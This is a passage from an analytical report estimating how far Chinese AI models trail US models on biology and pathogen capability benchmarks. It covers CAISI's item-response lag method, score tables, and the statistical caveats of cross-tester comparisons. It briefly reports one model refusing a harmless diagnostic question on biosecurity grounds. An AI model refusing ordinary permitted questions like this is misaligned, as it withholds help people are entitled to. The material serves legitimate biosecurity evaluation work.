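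The other comparison, bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), asked only one question, about how a method for removing human cells from patient samples works. Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, wrote the question and graded the answers. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 85% at maximum reasoning effort. At high effort, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 both scored 75%, so Kimi K3's apparent lead may come from the effort setting, although the two companies' "high" settings may not involve the same amount of reasoning.

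One question and one judge cannot rank models, but the test shows how refusals interfere with comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer on biosecurity grounds, although the question concerned an ordinary step in diagnosing infections. bede.im published the result on September 24, about six weeks before SecureBio found Opus 5.5 answering many more harmless prompts, so the model might answer the same question now.

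### CAISI's estimates of how far behind Chinese models are

CAISI produces the most widely usable comparison, an estimate of how many months a Chinese model trails the US frontier. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI put the lag at about eight months. The method and tests behind that figure do not support applying it to biology.

CAISI adapts item response theory, which exam boards use to score students who answer questions of varying difficulty. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the model's chance of success is

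$$
p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}.
$$

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time, and if it is one unit lower, 27%. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit a grid of results from 35 models.

The odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, equal $e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}$. When two models $A$ and $B$ attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out:

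$$
\frac{\text{odds}_A}{\text{odds}_B} = e^{\theta_A - \theta_B}.
$$

This makes it possible to compare models that did not attempt all the same tasks, as long as enough of the results overlap. For instance, CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of a set of hacking exercises and used the fitted model to estimate its score on the rest.

CAISI reports ability on a scale where each 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task are about 14 times as high ($10^{460/400}$). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

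CAISI estimates how many months a model lags by finding when the leading US models had about the same ability. V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

The statistical uncertainty in V4 Pro's ability is ±28 points. If the US frontier rose by about 460 points over those eight months, as the gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro suggests, 28 points is only about half a month of progress. The choice of tests matters far more. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, so the lag is six months shorter than in CAISI's estimate. CAISI's figure is more credible as an overall estimate because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public.

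CAISI's scores on individual tests show where the eight months come from:

| Subject | Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% (partly estimated) | 39 |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 5 |
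| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% | 0 |

The gap is more than 30 points on three tests, which cover hacking, translating software between programming languages, and solving abstract puzzles. Biology appears only in the two natural science tests, which also cover physics and chemistry. CAISI weighted the five subjects equally, so biology accounts for well under a fifth of the estimate.

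On the science tests alone, V4 Pro looks much closer to the US models. It scored 74% on FrontierScience, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 90% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 91%. Measured by those two tests, its lag might be closer to two months than eight. But a small gap near the top of a test can reflect a larger difference in ability. Going from 90% to 96% on GPQA-Diamond, for example, means cutting the error rate by more than half.

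Even a lag measured on science questions would not show how far a model trails in the biology skills that matter for weapons. Both tests consist of academic questions with short or multiple-choice answers, and neither measures whether a model can troubleshoot work with a pathogen. The method also gives each model a single ability score across all subjects. A model that is very good at biology and poor at programming gets an intermediate score, so its estimated lag is too long for biology and too short for programming.

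CAISI's July estimate for GLM-5.2 has the same limits. CAISI found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The estimated lag was therefore two months shorter when CAISI fitted the method to cyber tests alone. Fitting it to biology tests alone could change the lag by as much in either direction. On FrontierScience, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 79.0%, each with a standard error of about three points, so the gap is about one standard error of the difference. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 36 points.

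Estimating a biology lag would take the same kind of grid, with biology tests run on US and Chinese models from the past two years. SecureBio already has much of what CAISI would need. It says its public dashboard covers nine companies, more than three years of models and over a dozen measures.

Government institutes do not appear to have filled the gap since then. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026, updated August 12) covers only cyber. The institutes estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from a single 41-task test because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they attach a wider margin of error to the result. On that test, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Two weeks before the joint assessment first appeared, CAISI had published a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same test. The 2.6-point difference suggests that the set-up changed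 between the two assessments, even though CAISI took part in both.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that CAISI's next assessment of a Chinese model, published on September 17, was again about cyber. CAISI's latest biology result for a Chinese model therefore seems to be its July test of GLM-5.2's safeguards, which did not measure accuracy.

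### GPT-5.5 beside the best Chinese scores

Without a biology lag from one tester, a reader has to combine results from two. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on three text-only tests that Reflection AI later gave to eight Chinese models. The table sets GPT-5.5 beside the highest Chinese score on each:

| Test | Best Chinese model (Reflection AI) | GPT-5.5 (SecureBio) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Kimi K3, 59.3% | 56.2% | Kimi K3, by 3.1 points |
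| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | GLM-5.2, 60.7% | 64.7% | GPT-5.5, by 4.0 points |
| World-Class Biology | Kimi K3, 47.9% | 53.2% | GPT-5.5, by 5.3 points |

How well the scores can be compared depends on how closely the two testers' conditions match. If they match closely, Chinese models appear to have overtaken GPT-5.5 on routine laboratory knowledge but still trail on dangerous pathogens and the most advanced questions. That would be an important finding, since the last two are closer to what a US developer's danger threshold covers.

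Several conditions apply equally to all three rows:

- **Runs.** SecureBio ran each test at least ten times and Reflection AI three times, which makes GPT-5.5's scores steadier but not higher.
- **Settings.** SecureBio used "xhigh" reasoning effort, and Reflection AI used the highest effort each model offers along with the developer's recommended settings. These are reasonably well matched.
- **Filters.** OpenAI switched off its biology filter for SecureBio, while leaving the model's trained refusals in place. Reflection AI's biology protocol names no host for the Chinese models, so a filter is possible in principle. In practice, a filter as strict as the one Agarwal found on Moonshot's service would have kept Kimi K3 from scoring anywhere near 59%.
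- **Effort by the testers.** Both testers used written questions, without the further training or expert guidance that might draw out more. GPT-5.5 was a pre-release checkpoint, so the public model may differ slightly.

The table favours the Chinese models because it compares the highest of eight Chinese scores on each test with the score of a single US model. The effect is small here, since using Kimi K3 throughout would lower the Chinese score on the pathogen test from 60.7% to 60.0% and leave the other two unchanged. It would be larger on a test where the eight models' scores differed more because of chance than because of ability.

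The remaining conditions differ from test to test:

| | Molecular Biology | Human Pathogen | World-Class Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Probably the same 200 | Different releases | Probably the same 96 |
| Marking | Exact match for both | Exact match for both | Different model graders |
| GPT-5.5 refusals | None | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| Chinese refusals | Not measured | Not measured | Probably no more than 4.9% |

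### The molecular biology row

The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test gives the closest match. Reflection AI was still using the August 21, 2025 release in or after September 2026, so there was probably no newer one when SecureBio ran the test in April.

Kimi K3's 3.1-point lead amounts to about six questions out of 200. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap would be 4.9 points. They probably answered the same ones, so it should be smaller. If Kimi K3 alone got 23 questions right, GPT-5.5 alone got 17 right, and the models had the same result on the other 160, the standard error would be about 3.2 points, roughly the size of the lead. The lead would reach two standard errors only if the models' results differed on about ten questions or fewer, which is unlikely for models from different companies that each get more than 40% wrong.

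With a standard error of 3.2 points, the 95% range runs from a GPT-5.5 lead of about three points to a Kimi K3 lead of about nine. This row therefore does not show that Kimi K3 is better than GPT-5.5, but it makes a large US lead on this kind of knowledge unlikely. Undetected refusals by Kimi K3 would make such a lead even less likely. Qwen 3.8 Max scored 59.0%, so the result does not depend on a single Chinese model.

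If the two models are level, Chinese models trail on this test by at most about three months, the time between SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 and the release of Kimi K3. That is shorter than either of CAISI's overall estimates. It also concerns the least alarming of the three subjects, and anyone who quotes it should name the test.

### The human pathogen row

Reflection AI and SecureBio used different versions of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, since Reflection AI's version was released three months after SecureBio's run. The two reports don't show whether SecureBio changed only a few questions in between or replaced many.

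The four-point gap would be too small to interpret even on identical questions. The July release has 100 questions, so a four-point gap is four questions. For two separate sets of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 6.8 points, so changing the questions could easily move a score by more than four points.

Refusals are probably a smaller problem than the subject suggests, though Reflection AI did not measure them on this test. Beam refused more than 60% of BioTIER's dangerous requests, far more than any of the Chinese models, yet it came first on the pathogen test with 61.0%. If it had refused a tenth of the pathogen questions, it would have needed to answer about 68% of the rest correctly, more than GPT-5.5 did. Beam therefore probably refused few of them, and the Chinese models probably refused even fewer.

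The row still shows that GPT-5.5 and the leading Chinese models all scored about twice the expert reference of 31%. A US lead of 20 points is very unlikely unless the July questions are much easier than the April ones, but it isn't clear from the row whether the US or Chinese models are ahead.

### The World-Class Biology row

The gap is largest on World-Class Biology. Both testers describe a 96-question test, and Reflection AI used the release from February 27, 2026, five weeks before SecureBio's run, so the questions are probably the same. Refusals alone would probably not change which model scores higher. If Kimi K3 refused no more often than Beam, its upper limit is 52.8%, just below GPT-5.5's 53.2%. The two ranges would overlap, however, if SecureBio had already corrected GPT-5.5's score for refusals.

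The graders are the bigger difficulty, because this test requires free-form answers. Reflection AI's jury included GLM-5.2, which did not exist when SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, so SecureBio must have used a different grader. The gap is about five answers out of 96. A jury slightly stricter than SecureBio's grader could produce that gap even if the models knew the same amount, and a slightly more lenient one could make a larger gap look this small. The jury also included Kimi K2.6, which suggests it was lenient towards Kimi K3, but nobody has measured how the jury compares with SecureBio's grader.

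GPT-5.5 is probably ahead on this row, but confidence is low. Regrading both models' stored answers with one unrelated grader would resolve much of the doubt without requiring new answers from either model.

The questions or the graders therefore differ in both rows where GPT-5.5 leads. Chinese models appear to do well on routine biology and fall behind on harder or more dangerous topics. This pattern may be real, but mismatched tests could also have produced it. None of the three rows supports a firm ranking. There is no chemistry row because SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 covers only biology.

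### Newer US models

GPT-5.5 is no longer the best US model, so a Chinese model that matches it may still trail the US frontier. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on December 2, gives that OpenAI model a score of about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test. GPT-6 Astra scored roughly three points less, and GPT-5.5 had scored 52.0% in April. GPT-6.2 Astra also improved modestly on the pathogen test, but it scored lower than earlier models on molecular biology and World-Class Biology. A Chinese model's distance from the US frontier can therefore grow on one test while it shrinks on another.

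The same report helps compare scores from the two versions of the virology test. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both the original and VCT-V2, which SecureBio describes as more resistant to shortcuts, meaning ways of finding the right answer without the relevant knowledge. A model that relied more on shortcuts would lose points on VCT-V2, so this similarity may not carry over to DeepSeek or GLM models. Images also remain a problem, since GLM-5.2's 56.4% covers only the questions without images.

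SecureBio tested several copies of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared one checkpoint and differed only in their safeguards. Their refusal-corrected scores on the original virology test ranged from about 59% to 62%, a spread about as wide as Kimi K3's lead over GPT-5.5 in the molecular biology row.
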